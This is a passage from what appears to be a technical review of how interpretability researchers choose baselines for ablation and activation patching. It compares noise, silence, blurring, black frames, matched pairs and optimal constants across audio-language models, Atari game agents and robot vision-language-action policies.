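It is less clear how much of this carries over to audio-language models, which use Whisper's encoder but not its decoder. Aparin and colleagues reduced the rate at which large-v3 invents text for non-speech sounds from 86.9% to 27.3% by shifting the encoder's activations. *Calm-Whisper* achieved a large reduction by changing a few attention heads in the decoder, so both parts contribute to the invented text. Glazer and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate speech from non-speech perfectly using activations from the middle layers of Whisper's decoder, even for clips that Whisper had transcribed as words. If silent clips can be separated from speech in the same way, a silent run differs from a clean run in more than the attribute under study.

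Silence is a reasonable baseline for measuring what a voice contributes compared with no voice, provided that the researcher allows for missingness bias in audio. For a question about gender, comparing a woman's voice with a man's voice saying the same words would come closer to isolating what the researcher wants to vary than comparing it with silence.

### Changing one part of a recording

Several 2026 studies alter only part of the sound. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2-Audio spoken prompts such as "Metropolitan France's capital", which should continue with "Paris". A word that is one token in text can spread over many frames of audio, so they first used an alignment tool to find when the speaker says "Metropolitan France's". They then added Gaussian noise, with three times the standard deviation of the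 clean values, to those frames at the input to the encoder's first layer. Finally, they restored clean activations in nine neighbouring layers at a time.

On one of Chung and colleagues' two datasets, the effect was strongest in the encoder's layers 25 to 31, with a second peak late in the language model. They conclude that both parts encode facts. But restoring the encoder's final layers gives the language model a clean version of the name "France", from which the language model can recall the capital on its own. The encoder peak may therefore show where the spoken name is fully processed rather than where the fact is stored. Replacing "France" with "Italy" in the recording would leave the same ambiguity, because it also changes the encoder's output.

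In a further experiment, they edited the model's weights to change a fact, for example so that it would answer "Lyon". Editing one encoder layer scored 71.4 on a scale that rewards both successful changes and unchanged neighbouring facts, compared with 64.1 for one layer of the language model. This shows that the encoder is a useful place to intervene, but not that the original fact was stored there, since an edit could work by altering how the name reaches the language model.

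Cho and colleagues changed one fact in a synthetic spoken sentence instead of using noise. Because the two versions of a sentence rarely last equally long, they had a language model propose alternative wordings, slightly adjusted the speaking rate and padding, and discarded every pair whose recordings still had different numbers of audio tokens. This left 248 to 330 pairs for each kind of change for Qwen2-Audio. Keeping 20% of the model's components and giving the rest their activations from the altered recording reproduced more than 80% of the difference between the two versions. Circuits for audio generally needed more components than circuits for text.

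Cho and colleagues then studied prompts whose transcript contradicted the recording, and replaced the text circuit's activations with their means. When the transcript and recording disagreed about an adjective, this raised the share of Qwen2-Audio's answers that followed the recording from 33% to 82%. They conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio, but suppression isn't needed to explain the result. The model had to choose between two answers, so removing the evidence for one would favour the other even if the text never affected the audio's activations.

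Synthetic sentences with different words can't isolate how somebody speaks, so Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, used pairs of real recordings in which the same speaker says the same or nearly the same words with a different emotion or intonation. In four audio-language models, they copied the activation at the final position from one recording's run into the other's, at the late layer where they could best read the emotion or intonation from the model's state. Because they patched only the final position, the recordings didn't need to be the same length.

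Peng and Nuchged patched between happy and sad recordings, and between neutral and angry ones, in both directions. On one collection of recordings, all 16 resulting shifts in the log-odds of the answer had the expected sign, and shifts in opposite directions were about equal in size. The shifts were between 3.3 and 5.2 in Audio-Flamingo-3 and DeSTA2.5, but at most 0.6 in Phi-4-multimodal. They argue that the models often represent emotion and intonation correctly but don't fully use them in their answers. For example, DeSTA2.5 called every recording in the intonation test a statement, even though its activations separated questions from statements.

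Copying the final position's whole state at a late layer is likely to change the answer whatever the state contains, so the claim that models underuse what they represent rests mainly on the separate readings of the activations. The matched recordings still differ in loudness, pitch and timing. In two models, some of the features that most influenced the emotion answers correlated with loudness or its variation, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.73 on one set of acted recordings. People express emotion partly through loudness, so this is not necessarily a flaw, but a pair of neutral recordings at different volumes would show whether the models respond to the emotion or only to the volume.

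An experimenter can also keep the recording fixed and change the text, as *Beyond Text Following* (2026) did to study conflicts between the two. Restoring activations at the answer position recovered the audio-supported answer in 81% of cases on average, while restoring them at the audio positions never did. The second result follows from the design, because both runs contain the same recording, and the paper treats it as a negative control. As with the blue strawberry that appeared under two prompts, this result doesn't mean that the model ignores the audio.

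Subtracting one source from a mixture is the option most distinctive to audio. *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-Omni-30B is given a recording of a creaking door and footsteps and has to classify the door creak as present or absent. The score is the log probability of "present" minus that of "absent".

| Recording | Score | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Door and footsteps | 3.63 | Present |
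| Footsteps only | 2.87 | Absent |
| Door only | 0.88 | Present |

Removing the door sound lowers the score by about 0.75, which on its own would suggest that the model relies on the right sound. But removing the footsteps, which are irrelevant to the question, lowers the score by 2.75. The model also still answers "present" without the door sound. No single threshold could give the right answer for all three recordings, because the recording without the door sound scores higher than the one with only the door sound.

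Subtracting the footsteps leaves no seams and invents no content, but it may have left part of the clip silent, because the two sounds overlapped only partly. Some of the fall of 2.75 could be a response to that silence. Replacing the footsteps with another everyday sound would test this.

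## Observations and actions of game-playing and robot policies

A policy is a network that chooses actions, such as joystick moves in a video game or movements of a robot arm. Its observations are mostly images and text, so the baselines already described apply to them. But many policies take numbers that describe movement, and these have no obvious equivalent of a black patch or silence. A policy's output also changes its next input, because the camera's view changes when the robot moves, so the experimenter must decide whether to measure one predicted action or everything that follows from it.

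### Why no action is neutral

A network can receive movement as past actions, joint positions, action tokens or proposed actions. Joint positions are observations, but *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?* (2026) points out that they are the only input in the same physical space as the output actions. Vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements, take joint positions in different forms. π0.5 takes them as text in its prompt, OpenVLA-OFT as a vector among the language model's tokens, and GR00T N1 as a vector in the part that generates actions.

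Some models produce a movement as a sequence of action tokens. According to *VLA-Trace* (2026), OpenVLA predicts these tokens one at a time, with each becoming an input for the next, while π0.5 generates continuous movements by flow matching, which starts from random numbers. A world model takes a proposed action as input and predicts the next state of the environment.

Zero is a meaningful value for all of these quantities:

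| Quantity | What zero means |
|---|---|
| Joint torque | The arm falls under its own weight |
| Joint velocity | The arm holds still |
| Joint position | The arm is in one particular pose |
| Steering angle | The car drives straight ahead |

A robot forearm with a mass of 2 kg, whose centre of mass is 0.3 m from the elbow, needs a torque of 2 × 9.8 × 0.3, or about 5.9 newton metres, to stay horizontal. Setting the torque to zero makes it drop. But if a separate controller already compensates for gravity, the arm stays where it is when the command is zero. The effect of a zero command therefore depends on the machine as well as on the network.

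The mean can be worse. Suppose drivers in the training data avoided an obstacle by steering 20 degrees left half the time and 20 degrees right the other half. The mean steering angle is zero, which sends the car straight into the obstacle. That angle never occurs in the data, just as the mean never occurs for the activation that is always +1 or −1.

Drawing a past action from another recording gives a real value, but it may contradict the current image. If the experimenter changes the last command from "left" to "right", the camera still shows the car on the left. A simulator could repeat the last step with "right", but then the image would change too, so the measured effect would no longer come from the action input alone. The choice between independent and conditional filling involves the same tradeoff.

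The problem is smaller for a world model, because many actions can follow the same state. An experimenter can replace "push left" with "push right" without contradicting the image, and a simulator can compute the correct next state for both. This is close to swapping "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", although the effect still depends on which alternative the experimenter picks.

### Blurring game frames

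Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, measured which parts of the screen influence agents that play Atari games. They blurred one small spot of the current frame at a time:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

I is the original frame, reduced to 80 by 80 pixels, and A is the same frame after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. M is a soft-edged spot with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, and ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The saliency of the spot is

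S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

where π(I) is the list of logits for all possible actions. Greydanus and colleagues describe the blur as making the agent less certain of where an object is, and they avoided grey squares because these add colour and edges.

Greydanus and colleagues' agent for Pong, a simple tennis game, beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with an unreturnable shot. While the agent prepared this shot, its own paddle was salient but the ball was not. The researchers conclude that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that exploits a predictable opponent.

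The choice of baseline could also explain the ball's low saliency. Blurring the ball leaves its rough position visible. Greydanus and colleagues also blurred only the current frame, and the network has a memory, so it could still use the sharp ball from earlier frames. Low saliency therefore shows that the agent did not need a sharp ball in this frame, but not that it ignored the ball. Changing the opponent's behaviour would test the conclusion more directly.

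The score can also be high when the agent's behaviour doesn't change. If a blur raises the logits of all six actions by 1, their probabilities stay the same, but S is ½ × 6 = 3.

Greydanus and colleagues also trained agents on frames with extra pixels that encoded an expert player's most probable action. The saliency maps helped people with no background in machine learning recognise agents that relied on these pixels. This is good evidence that the method can reveal an unwanted cue, at least when the cue is isolated and was added by the experimenter.

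### Changing the game instead of the picture

A program draws each game frame from a list of facts, such as the position of the ball and which bricks remain. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used Toybox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers edit this list. The program draws the edited frame without seams or traces of removed objects. Photographs have no such list, so an inpainter has to estimate what was behind a removed object.

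Atrey and colleagues surveyed how researchers used saliency maps. In 11 papers they found 46 claims about agents, of which only three had more direct experimental evidence. They then tested three hypotheses of this kind on agents trained to play Breakout and Amidar.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and can score quickly by opening a tunnel through it. The tunnel was highly salient, which suggests that the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the bricks sideways, and the tunnel's saliency fell in some positions and rose in others. It also changed when they reflected the bricks, ball and paddle together.

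In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down from 3,000, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the saliency of the score followed much the same pattern as before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was only 0.04 to 0.27 across the four changes. Saliency therefore did not predict how much the agent's play depended on the score.

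The third hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they approach. Moving them closer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

These experiments test what researchers infer from saliency maps, but they don't remove the need for a baseline, because one of the three kinds of map was made by blurring. A valid game state can also be unfamiliar to the agent. A score that counts down from 3,000 is easy to draw but never occurs in normal play, and an agent that always opens its tunnel on the same side may never have seen a tunnel on the other side. The change in saliency after moving the bricks could partly reflect that unfamiliarity, but it still contradicts the general claim that the agent recognises tunnels wherever they are.

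### A benchmark of saliency methods

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compares five saliency methods on four Atari games. One uses Greydanus and colleagues' blur, and another slides a black or grey square across the frame. The agents assign each action a value, an estimate of the reward that will follow. The test starts with a frame covered in black or random pixels, then uncovers 84 pixels at a time, from most to least salient. A map scores better the faster the value of the chosen action rises.

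The methods have many settings, so Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations on ten game states and kept the best that took no more than three seconds per map. The settings made a large difference. For the blur, a radius of 2 pixels scored 3.08 and a radius of 3 scored 0.94, but the better setting took 5.8 seconds, which exceeded the limit. For a single-pixel square, black scored 6.76 and grey scored 3.44.

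The final test used 1,000 states from each game. These are the scores for the sliding square, with a random ranking of the pixels for comparison:

| Game | Black square, black test | Grey square, black test | Random ranking, black test | Black square, random test | Grey square, random test | Random ranking, random test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.85 |
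| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.99 | 2.13 | −0.72 | −0.83 | −2.21 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.56 | −0.70 | 0.07 | −1.10 |

When the test used black, grey squares did no better than a random ranking in any game. When the test used random pixels, grey beat black in three of the four games. Scores varied widely between states, but the same method went from one of the best to useless depending on whether its fill suited the test. Blurring had the same problem, doing well with random pixels and poorly with black.

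Black has an advantage as a baseline in these games because most of them have a nearly black background. A black square therefore removes an object and changes little else, much as if the game had drawn the frame without the object. Black squares rarely have this effect in photographs.

The result also depended on which output Huber and colleagues measured. An action's value combines how good the situation is with how much better that action is than the others. With black as the baseline, SARFA, a method that focuses on the chosen action, was best at finding what affected the action's advantage over the others. The displayed score shows how well the game is going but not which way to move. None of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted it, while all the other methods regularly did.

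Huber and colleagues also randomised the agents' weights, starting at the output layer. Randomising that layer alone changed the blur method's maps surprisingly little. Replacing blur with black made almost no difference, but scoring only the chosen action instead of all actions made the maps much more sensitive to the randomisation, so the weakness came from the output measure rather than the baseline.

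### Exchanging the meanings of actions

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) tested different baselines for actions. They trained a language model on programs that steer a robot around an 8 by 8 grid with five commands, including "move", "turn left" and "turn right". The training data showed the grid before and after each program, but not in between.

Jin and Rinard then trained a probe, a small classifier, to read the robot's position and direction at each intermediate step from the model's activations. The probe might succeed by working out the position from the commands itself, even if the model had not. To control for this, they trained another probe on the same activations, but with labels computed as if the commands had different meanings. If the first probe is more accurate, the model must have learned something about the commands' real meanings.

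The main experiment altered the meanings so that "turn right" meant turn left, "turn left" meant move, and "move" meant turn right. On steps where the training data determined the answer, a probe with two hidden layers was right about 51% of the time with the original meanings, roughly 15 percentage points more often than with the altered ones.

Jin and Rinard also tried two simpler swaps. Swapping "move" and "turn left" gave nearly the same results as the main experiment, while swapping "turn left" and "turn right" gave differences that were essentially noise around zero.

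A short program shows why. Suppose the robot starts at column 4, row 4, facing north, and receives "move, turn right, move".

| Meanings of the commands | Final position | Final direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Column 5, row 5 | East |
| "Turn left" and "turn right" swapped | Column 3, row 5 | West |
| "Move" and "turn left" swapped | Column 4, row 4 | West |

Swapping left and right mirrors the robot's position, so a probe can obtain the new position from the original by reversing one direction. Swapping "move" and "turn left" changes how far the robot travels, so the two sets of labels have less in common.

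Jin and Rinard prove that one positive result from a suitable baseline is enough to show that the model has learned something, but a result of zero doesn't show that it has learned nothing. A result of zero can also mislead in steering, because a component that registers how sharply a car turns will show no effect when "20 degrees left" becomes "20 degrees right".

However, this was a probing experiment on discrete actions, which changed the probe's labels but never replaced an action in the model's input. It shows that the choice between two reasonable alternatives can determine whether an effect appears, but it does not show what should replace a torque or a joint angle.

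### One predicted action or a whole episode

Studies of robot models measure effects in two ways. An open-loop test compares the movements a policy predicts for a recorded input, without carrying them out. A closed-loop test, or rollout, lets the policy act until the task succeeds or fails, so each movement affects the next observation. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear case in which the two tests would favour different baselines.

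They tested π0.5 and GR00T on simulated tabletop tasks, with one camera overlooking the scene and another on the robot's wrist. They replaced one camera's images with black frames, or froze the image at the moment the fault began. These are the results for π0.5, as percentages of episodes, when the fault lasted from the start:

| Camera images | Task succeeded | Moved another object by over 2 cm | Exceeded a joint's speed limit |
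|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera black | 23.3 | 14.0 | 0.0 |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7 | 39.3 | 85.3 |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0 | 42.7 | 38.0 |

A frozen frame is a real image of the right scene, so it would be a better baseline than a black frame in most tests of a single prediction. However, it has no effect at the first step, when it is identical to the live image. When the wrist camera froze, the robot's movements pointed in almost the same direction as normal for the first 20 steps, with a median cosine similarity of at least 0.99. By steps 50 to 79, the similarity was close to zero. Black frames could change the direction immediately, but they did less damage overall. An open-loop test at the start of the episode would therefore have ranked black frames as the more damaging fault, which is wrong for the task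 as a whole.

On a physical robot, π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials with normal images, nine with a black image from the scene camera and five with a frozen one. It failed every trial in which the wrist camera's image was black or frozen.

Suh and colleagues also used the simulator to hide selected objects from one camera while leaving them physically in place. This reveals the exact background, which an inpainter would have to guess. π0.5 without joint readings still succeeded 75.3% of the time when the scene camera showed the palm of the gripper but no other part of the robot. Hiding the gripper's fingers from the wrist camera reduced success to 25.3%. However, the hidden parts can still push things, so part of the effect may come from the mismatch between what the camera shows and what happens physically.

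The size of an effect on a single action can't show how much that effect matters for the task. *DyQ-VLA* (2026) added the same offset to a robot's action at two points in an episode, and the robot recovered in one case but failed in the other. Offsets of equal size in different directions also led to different outcomes.

Rollouts have the opposite drawback, since the clean and corrupted runs are in different situations after a few steps. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) describes a way to isolate the immediate effect of the corruption. The simulator replays a normal episode, and at each state the model receives the corrupted image with the same random numbers for generating its action. The robot never carries out the resulting action, so every comparison starts from an identical state.

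### Instructions and matched scenes

Wulff and Cangelosi corrupted only the instruction and used an open-loop test. For 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations, they measured how far the predicted movement departed from the recorded one. They acknowledge that this shows that the instruction influences the action, but not that the model interprets the instruction correctly. If "left" were reversed to "right", a robot that obeyed the new instruction would also depart from a recording in which the arm moved left.

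They mostly used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient instead of rerunning the model for each patch. The estimates correlated with the real patching effects at 0.95 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 in π0.5. When they reversed directions in π0.5's instructions, the estimated and real effects had opposite signs. Attribution patching assumes that the output changes linearly between the clean and corrupted activations, which is a poor assumption when a reversed word sends the arm somewhere else.

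In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) removed the instruction in full rollouts. π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on a set of tasks that all use the same scene, so that only the instruction identifies the goal. It fell less, from 91.0% to 31.6%, on a second set, where the scene itself gives clues to the goal. The difference was larger for OpenVLA-OFT, whose success rate fell from 98% to 12% on the first set and from 100% to 96% on the second. Removing the instruction therefore measures what the words add to a particular scene, not how well a model understands language in general.

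*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports both open-loop and closed-loop tests. The researchers used matched pairs in which two objects, such as an apple and a banana, swapped places, or the instruction named the other object. They patched activations in π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot at the first step of each episode, then calculated the path that the predicted actions would produce. Their score extends the normalised effect to paths:

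E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_o, τ_ref − τ_o⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ_o‖²

Here τ_o is the original path, τ_patch is the path after the patch, and τ_ref is the path when the model is asked for the other object in the same scene. The angle brackets mean that two paths are multiplied coordinate by coordinate and the results summed. If the reference ends 10 cm to the left of the original and the patched path ends 5 cm to the left and 10 cm too high, then for the end points E = (5 × 10 + 10 × 0) / 10² = 0.5. The unwanted upward movement doesn't affect the score, so a clean half-correction would score the same as one that also disturbs the arm.

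Replacing what MolmoBot's action generator reads from layer 24 alone gave an effect of more than 0.5, and replacing three neighbouring layers brought it close to 0.7. The researchers then trained a version of MolmoBot that keeps only the connections from layers 23 to 25. Over 3,000 simulated episodes, it succeeded 46.7% of the time, compared with 46.9% for the original. When they instead adapted the original model to use one layer, it succeeded 44.5% of the time with layer 24 and 17.8% with layer 12.

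This is unusually strong support for a patching result, because the test did not reuse the baseline used to find the layer. It shows that a model can work well with these connections after further training, but not that the original model used only these. The matched scenes also removed the need to choose a neutral action, since both paths in each pair lead to a real object.

### Replacing activations during a rollout

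Grant and colleagues also recorded activations while a robot model carried out one task and inserted them step by step while the model was running on another. In π0.5, the resulting actions were closer to the recorded task than to the current one 99.6% of the time, over 1,968 episodes. A random vector of the same length gave about 50%, which is chance level. On a physical robot arm, the recorded activations made the arm perform the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, compared with 1 of 48 for random vectors.

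The random vectors are a useful control for general damage and show that the recorded activations specify a particular movement. Grant and colleagues also conclude that the model binds its movements to fixed coordinates rather than to the objects it is shown. Their evidence is that after they moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still reached for the object's old position in all 50 trials with recorded activations.

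But this follows largely from the method, which replaced the whole state of all the action tokens in the last two of the action generator's 18 layers and so left the current image almost no way to affect the output. Without an insertion, the robot went to the object's new position. Other research has found that such models often fail when objects move, which is better evidence for the paper's conclusion than the insertions are.

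They also set whole layers to zero. In X-VLA, zeroing any single layer reduced success to 0%. In SmolVLA, zeroing one layer of the action generator lowered average success on one set of tasks only from 74.8% to 71.0%. As with the registers in DINO, X-VLA may have failed because it needs a normal value in every layer, not because every layer holds essential information about the task.

*Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* (2026) includes a random-head control in its tests of models that predict both video and actions. The researchers zeroed attention heads they had linked to motion, then zeroed the same number of random heads in the same episodes. Success fell more with the motion heads, so the damage depended on which heads were zeroed. However, the motion heads may also have had activations further from zero, which would make zeroing them a larger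 change.

A substitute input taken from real data can also mislead. The robot model in *Z-sight* (2026) generates actions partly from features of the view it predicts for the near future. When the researchers replaced these with features of the present view, the error in its actions rose by 28.3% on recorded episodes. The present view is realistic, but using it as the prediction implies that nothing will move. In another test, the researchers supplied the true future features with added noise, and the error fell on every task. The present-view features had no added noise, so the two tests differed in both content and noise level.

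### Evidence on joint readings and continuous actions

The effect of removing joint readings differs between open-loop and closed-loop tests. In *Let It Be Simple* (2026), a policy without joint readings followed recorded demonstrations about as accurately as the full policy, with 0.93 to 1.03 times its error. In closed-loop rollouts, however, it succeeded in only 2.0% of long tasks and 18.2% of tasks that varied the target object.

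The researchers then used the simulator to restore the exact state just before the grasp in episodes where this policy had failed. From there, the full policy completed 94.4% of the episodes, and the policy without joint readings completed 5.6%. Because both started from the same state, earlier mistakes can't explain the difference. This kind of test isn't possible with a photograph, because nobody can return the scene to the moment it was taken and run it again.

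*Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the value of joint readings. Policies trained without them had much higher average success in new positions, at 85% rather than 0% when the height changed and 64% rather than 6% when objects moved horizontally. These policies had two wide-angle wrist cameras and predicted movements relative to the gripper's current position, so vision could replace the information from the joint readings. Both results come from comparing whole policies, and neither shows what a given policy would do if one joint reading had a different value.

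Zero can be a harmless input if the network was trained with it. *When Absolute State Fails* (2026) describes a policy meant to receive the robot's position relative to the start of each planned movement. Without a history of earlier observations, this relative position carries no information, and the researchers supplied a constant zero instead. The zero is uninformative because it never varies, but that doesn't make zero a suitable replacement in a policy trained on changing joint angles.

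Grant and colleagues came closest to testing an average over continuous movement. π0.5 plans 50 steps at once, with one token per step. They passed these tokens' activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds activations from a small set of features, either separately or after averaging over all 50 steps. Averaging reduced success from 81% to 3%. They explain that averaging erases the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. In SmolVLA, averaging made almost no difference. In OpenVLA-OFT, it reduced success from 80% to 7%, but success didn't collapse when they wrote the result back into the model in another way. The experiment averaged activations within one plan, so it doesn't show what happens when an average replaces an action in the input.

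None of these studies compared different replacement values for the same continuous action input, such as a past torque or steering angle, so they provide no direct evidence on which baseline is best for continuous actions. The argument against using zero or the mean is based on what those values would make a machine do. Jin and Rinard's results on discrete commands and the experiments on activations support it indirectly.

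## What would make a baseline principled

When no experiment has compared the candidate baselines, as with continuous actions, researchers have to choose one by argument. A baseline is principled if there is a reason to use it that doesn't depend on the results it gives. The literature contains five such reasons, and each would rule out some of the replacements described so far.

### A baseline without information

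The effect of a part is the difference between the output with and without its information. If the replacement still carries some of that information, the measured difference is too small. The baseline should therefore carry no information about the input or about the output that depends on it.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* defines a replacement as "total ablation" if it is statistically independent of the input. Zeros, means and resampled activations meet this definition, but activations from a matched input and the original value with added noise do not.

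However, a baseline's independence from the input doesn't determine how the network will respond to it. If one component of a classifier is always set to its activation for "goat", that component carries no information about the photograph, but it still biases the classifier towards "goat". Every constant is independent of the input, so this criterion gives no reason to prefer 0 over 7 or a million.

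A defender of the criterion could also require the baseline to leave the network undecided. People hope that silence does this, though its neutrality is disputed. But many baselines can leave a network equally undecided. For example, if an output of 1.0 means "undecided" for the network that computes 2 × brightness + 3 × edge strength, then a baseline with brightness 0.5 and no edges is neutral, and so is one with brightness 0.2 and edge strength 0.2. For an image with brightness 0.5 and edge strength 0.4, the effects of brightness and edge strength are 0 and 1.2 relative to the first baseline, but 0.6 each relative to the second, so neutrality alone doesn't settle whether brightness matters.

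### A baseline within the training distribution

Interpretability researchers usually want to know how a network computes its output on ordinary inputs. An unfamiliar input or activation can trigger computations that ordinary inputs never do, so the baseline should stay within the training distribution.

Patching in real activations doesn't guarantee that the resulting state is one the network would naturally produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof with two neurons whose natural pairs of values all lie within a circle of radius r. One input produces (r, 0) and another produces (0, r). Copying the first neuron's value from the first input into the second gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, at √2 × r from the centre, even though each neuron's value occurs naturally. The same can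 happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* objects that this criterion makes little sense for components. The other neurons in a layer almost determine any one neuron's value, so nearly every intervention creates a combination that never occurs naturally. Taken literally, the criterion would forbid most experiments on components while permitting the goat activation, which is familiar but misleading.

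Grant and colleagues reply that only some departures matter. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, then adding a vector v with Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. A departure is "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, which produces the expected output through a route natural inputs never use. Whether a departure does harm depends on the claim. Adding v doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output, but it can mislead someone who studies the individual weights.

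Liu and Chen (2026) found in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that measuring how far an activation lies from natural ones doesn't reveal the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They set the pathways' thresholds just above the highest value any test prompt reached, so the models' normal answers stayed the same. When an intervention succeeded, they switched the pathway off to see whether the success had depended on it.

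One task used prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", where the model chooses between "he" and "she". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway. These successes therefore tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did.

Examining the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each neuron in those layers to its range in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed single neurons out of their range. When every neuron stayed in its range but the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A refinement that also covered combinations helped in some models but not in others. So we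 have no reliable general test for whether an unfamiliar activation has spoiled an experiment.

### A baseline that changes only one feature

The argument for matched pairs is that any difference between two runs can cause an effect, so the baseline should change only the feature under study.

The difficulty is that the number of changed features depends on how we describe them. Turning a traffic light from green to red changes what drivers should do, the colour of some pixels and the position of the lit lamp. An editor can't change what drivers should do without changing pixels.

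Researchers can address this by using several pairs with different side effects. A second pair could show a police officer waving cars through or holding up a hand. A component that responds to both pairs is more likely to represent the need to stop than the colour red. For text, Heimersheim and Nanda give the related advice to use narrow changes when exploring what each component tracks, and a wide set of prompts that varies every part of the hypothesis when confirming a circuit. Even then, these tests don't cover features that no pair varied.

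### A baseline that is the optimum of an objective

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* calls the optimal constant "in a certain sense, a canonical choice". It starts by asking how well the model could have done on a task without the component, and relies on four premises:

1. Performance means closeness to the full model's predictions on that task.
2. The experimenter changes only the component's value.
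3. The new value carries no information about the input.
4. If two values meet these conditions and one does more damage, the loss of information can't explain the extra damage, because both values remove all of it.

The best measure of the lost information is therefore the damage done by the least harmful value. Even this value can do some damage beyond the loss of information, because a component that normally sends a strong and exact signal may have no value that works as "unknown" in the network.

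The result depends on the loss function and the data. Suppose the next layer passes on two components' activations unchanged. Component A is 0 on 70% of inputs and 10 on the other 30%. Component B is −4 on half of inputs and 4 on the other half. The component with the larger loss counts as more important.

| Loss and data | Optimal constant for A | Loss for A | Loss for B | More important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
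| Squared error | 3 | 21 | 16 | A |
| Absolute error | 0 | 3 | 4 | B |
| Squared error, but A is 10 on only 10% of inputs | 1 | 9 | 16 | B |

Changing the loss function or the data changes both the optimal constant and the order of the components. The optimal constant also isn't always unique. For B, every value from −4 to 4 is equally good under absolute error.

The first premise also involves a choice, because an experimenter could compare the ablated model with the right answers instead of the full model's predictions. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* gives the example of a model that finds a nearly optimal solution and then adds noise, which changes its predictions but not its average performance. The noise matters if the comparison is with the full model's predictions, but not if it is with the right answers.

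One argument for the optimal constant is that it requires only a loss function and a dataset, which researchers already need to measure the effect of any ablation, including zero ablation. Zero ablation makes a further assumption about what absence looks like. The optimal constant is therefore canonical for a given loss, dataset and question, but not for the network as a whole. The paper similarly acknowledges in its appendix that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure of importance is correct.

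Optimisation can also exploit the model. Liu and Chen tested distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction in the activations that controls a chosen variable. They ran it on the "he" or "she" task in models with planted pathways that pushed single neurons out of range. In 81% to 100% of the search's successes, most of the effect came from those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%.

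An optimal constant has much less freedom because it is the same for every input, but a circuit test may train thousands of constants at once. The size of the risk depends on whether ordinary models contain such pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on single neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on a grammar task when Liu and Chen barred the search from using the directions that normally carry the information.

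The objective doesn't have to select a single value. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, split a network's weights into simple parts and call a part unimportant for an input only if they can shrink it by any amount without changing the output. This must also hold when they shrink other unimportant parts at the same time. They multiply each part by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

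where g is the part's estimated importance and r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays whole, and one with g = 0 can take any size from nothing to full. The method recovered the known mechanisms of several toy networks. It replaces the arbitrary choice of one baseline with a demand that many baselines agree, though all of them lie between the original value and zero.

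### A baseline that matches the question

If every effect is a contrast between two conditions, and a complete question names both of them, then the question determines the baseline. On this view, there is a correct ablation for every question that is clear enough:

- Could the rest of the network produce this behaviour from scratch? Use zeros. An attention head in a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a zero means that it adds nothing.
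- How does the network typically behave when this component carries no information about the input? Resample from many inputs.
- How badly could this component disrupt the output? Search for the most harmful value.
- Why does the model answer "puppy" rather than "goat"? Use a matched pair.

Miller and colleagues agree that the ablation partly determines the task, but they add that there often isn't a clearly correct method. They compared seven earlier studies of circuits, which differed in six choices:

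- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths
- what value to insert
- which token positions to change
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

No two of the seven studies matched on all six choices. A question such as "Which parts of the model pick the right name?" determines very few of those choices.

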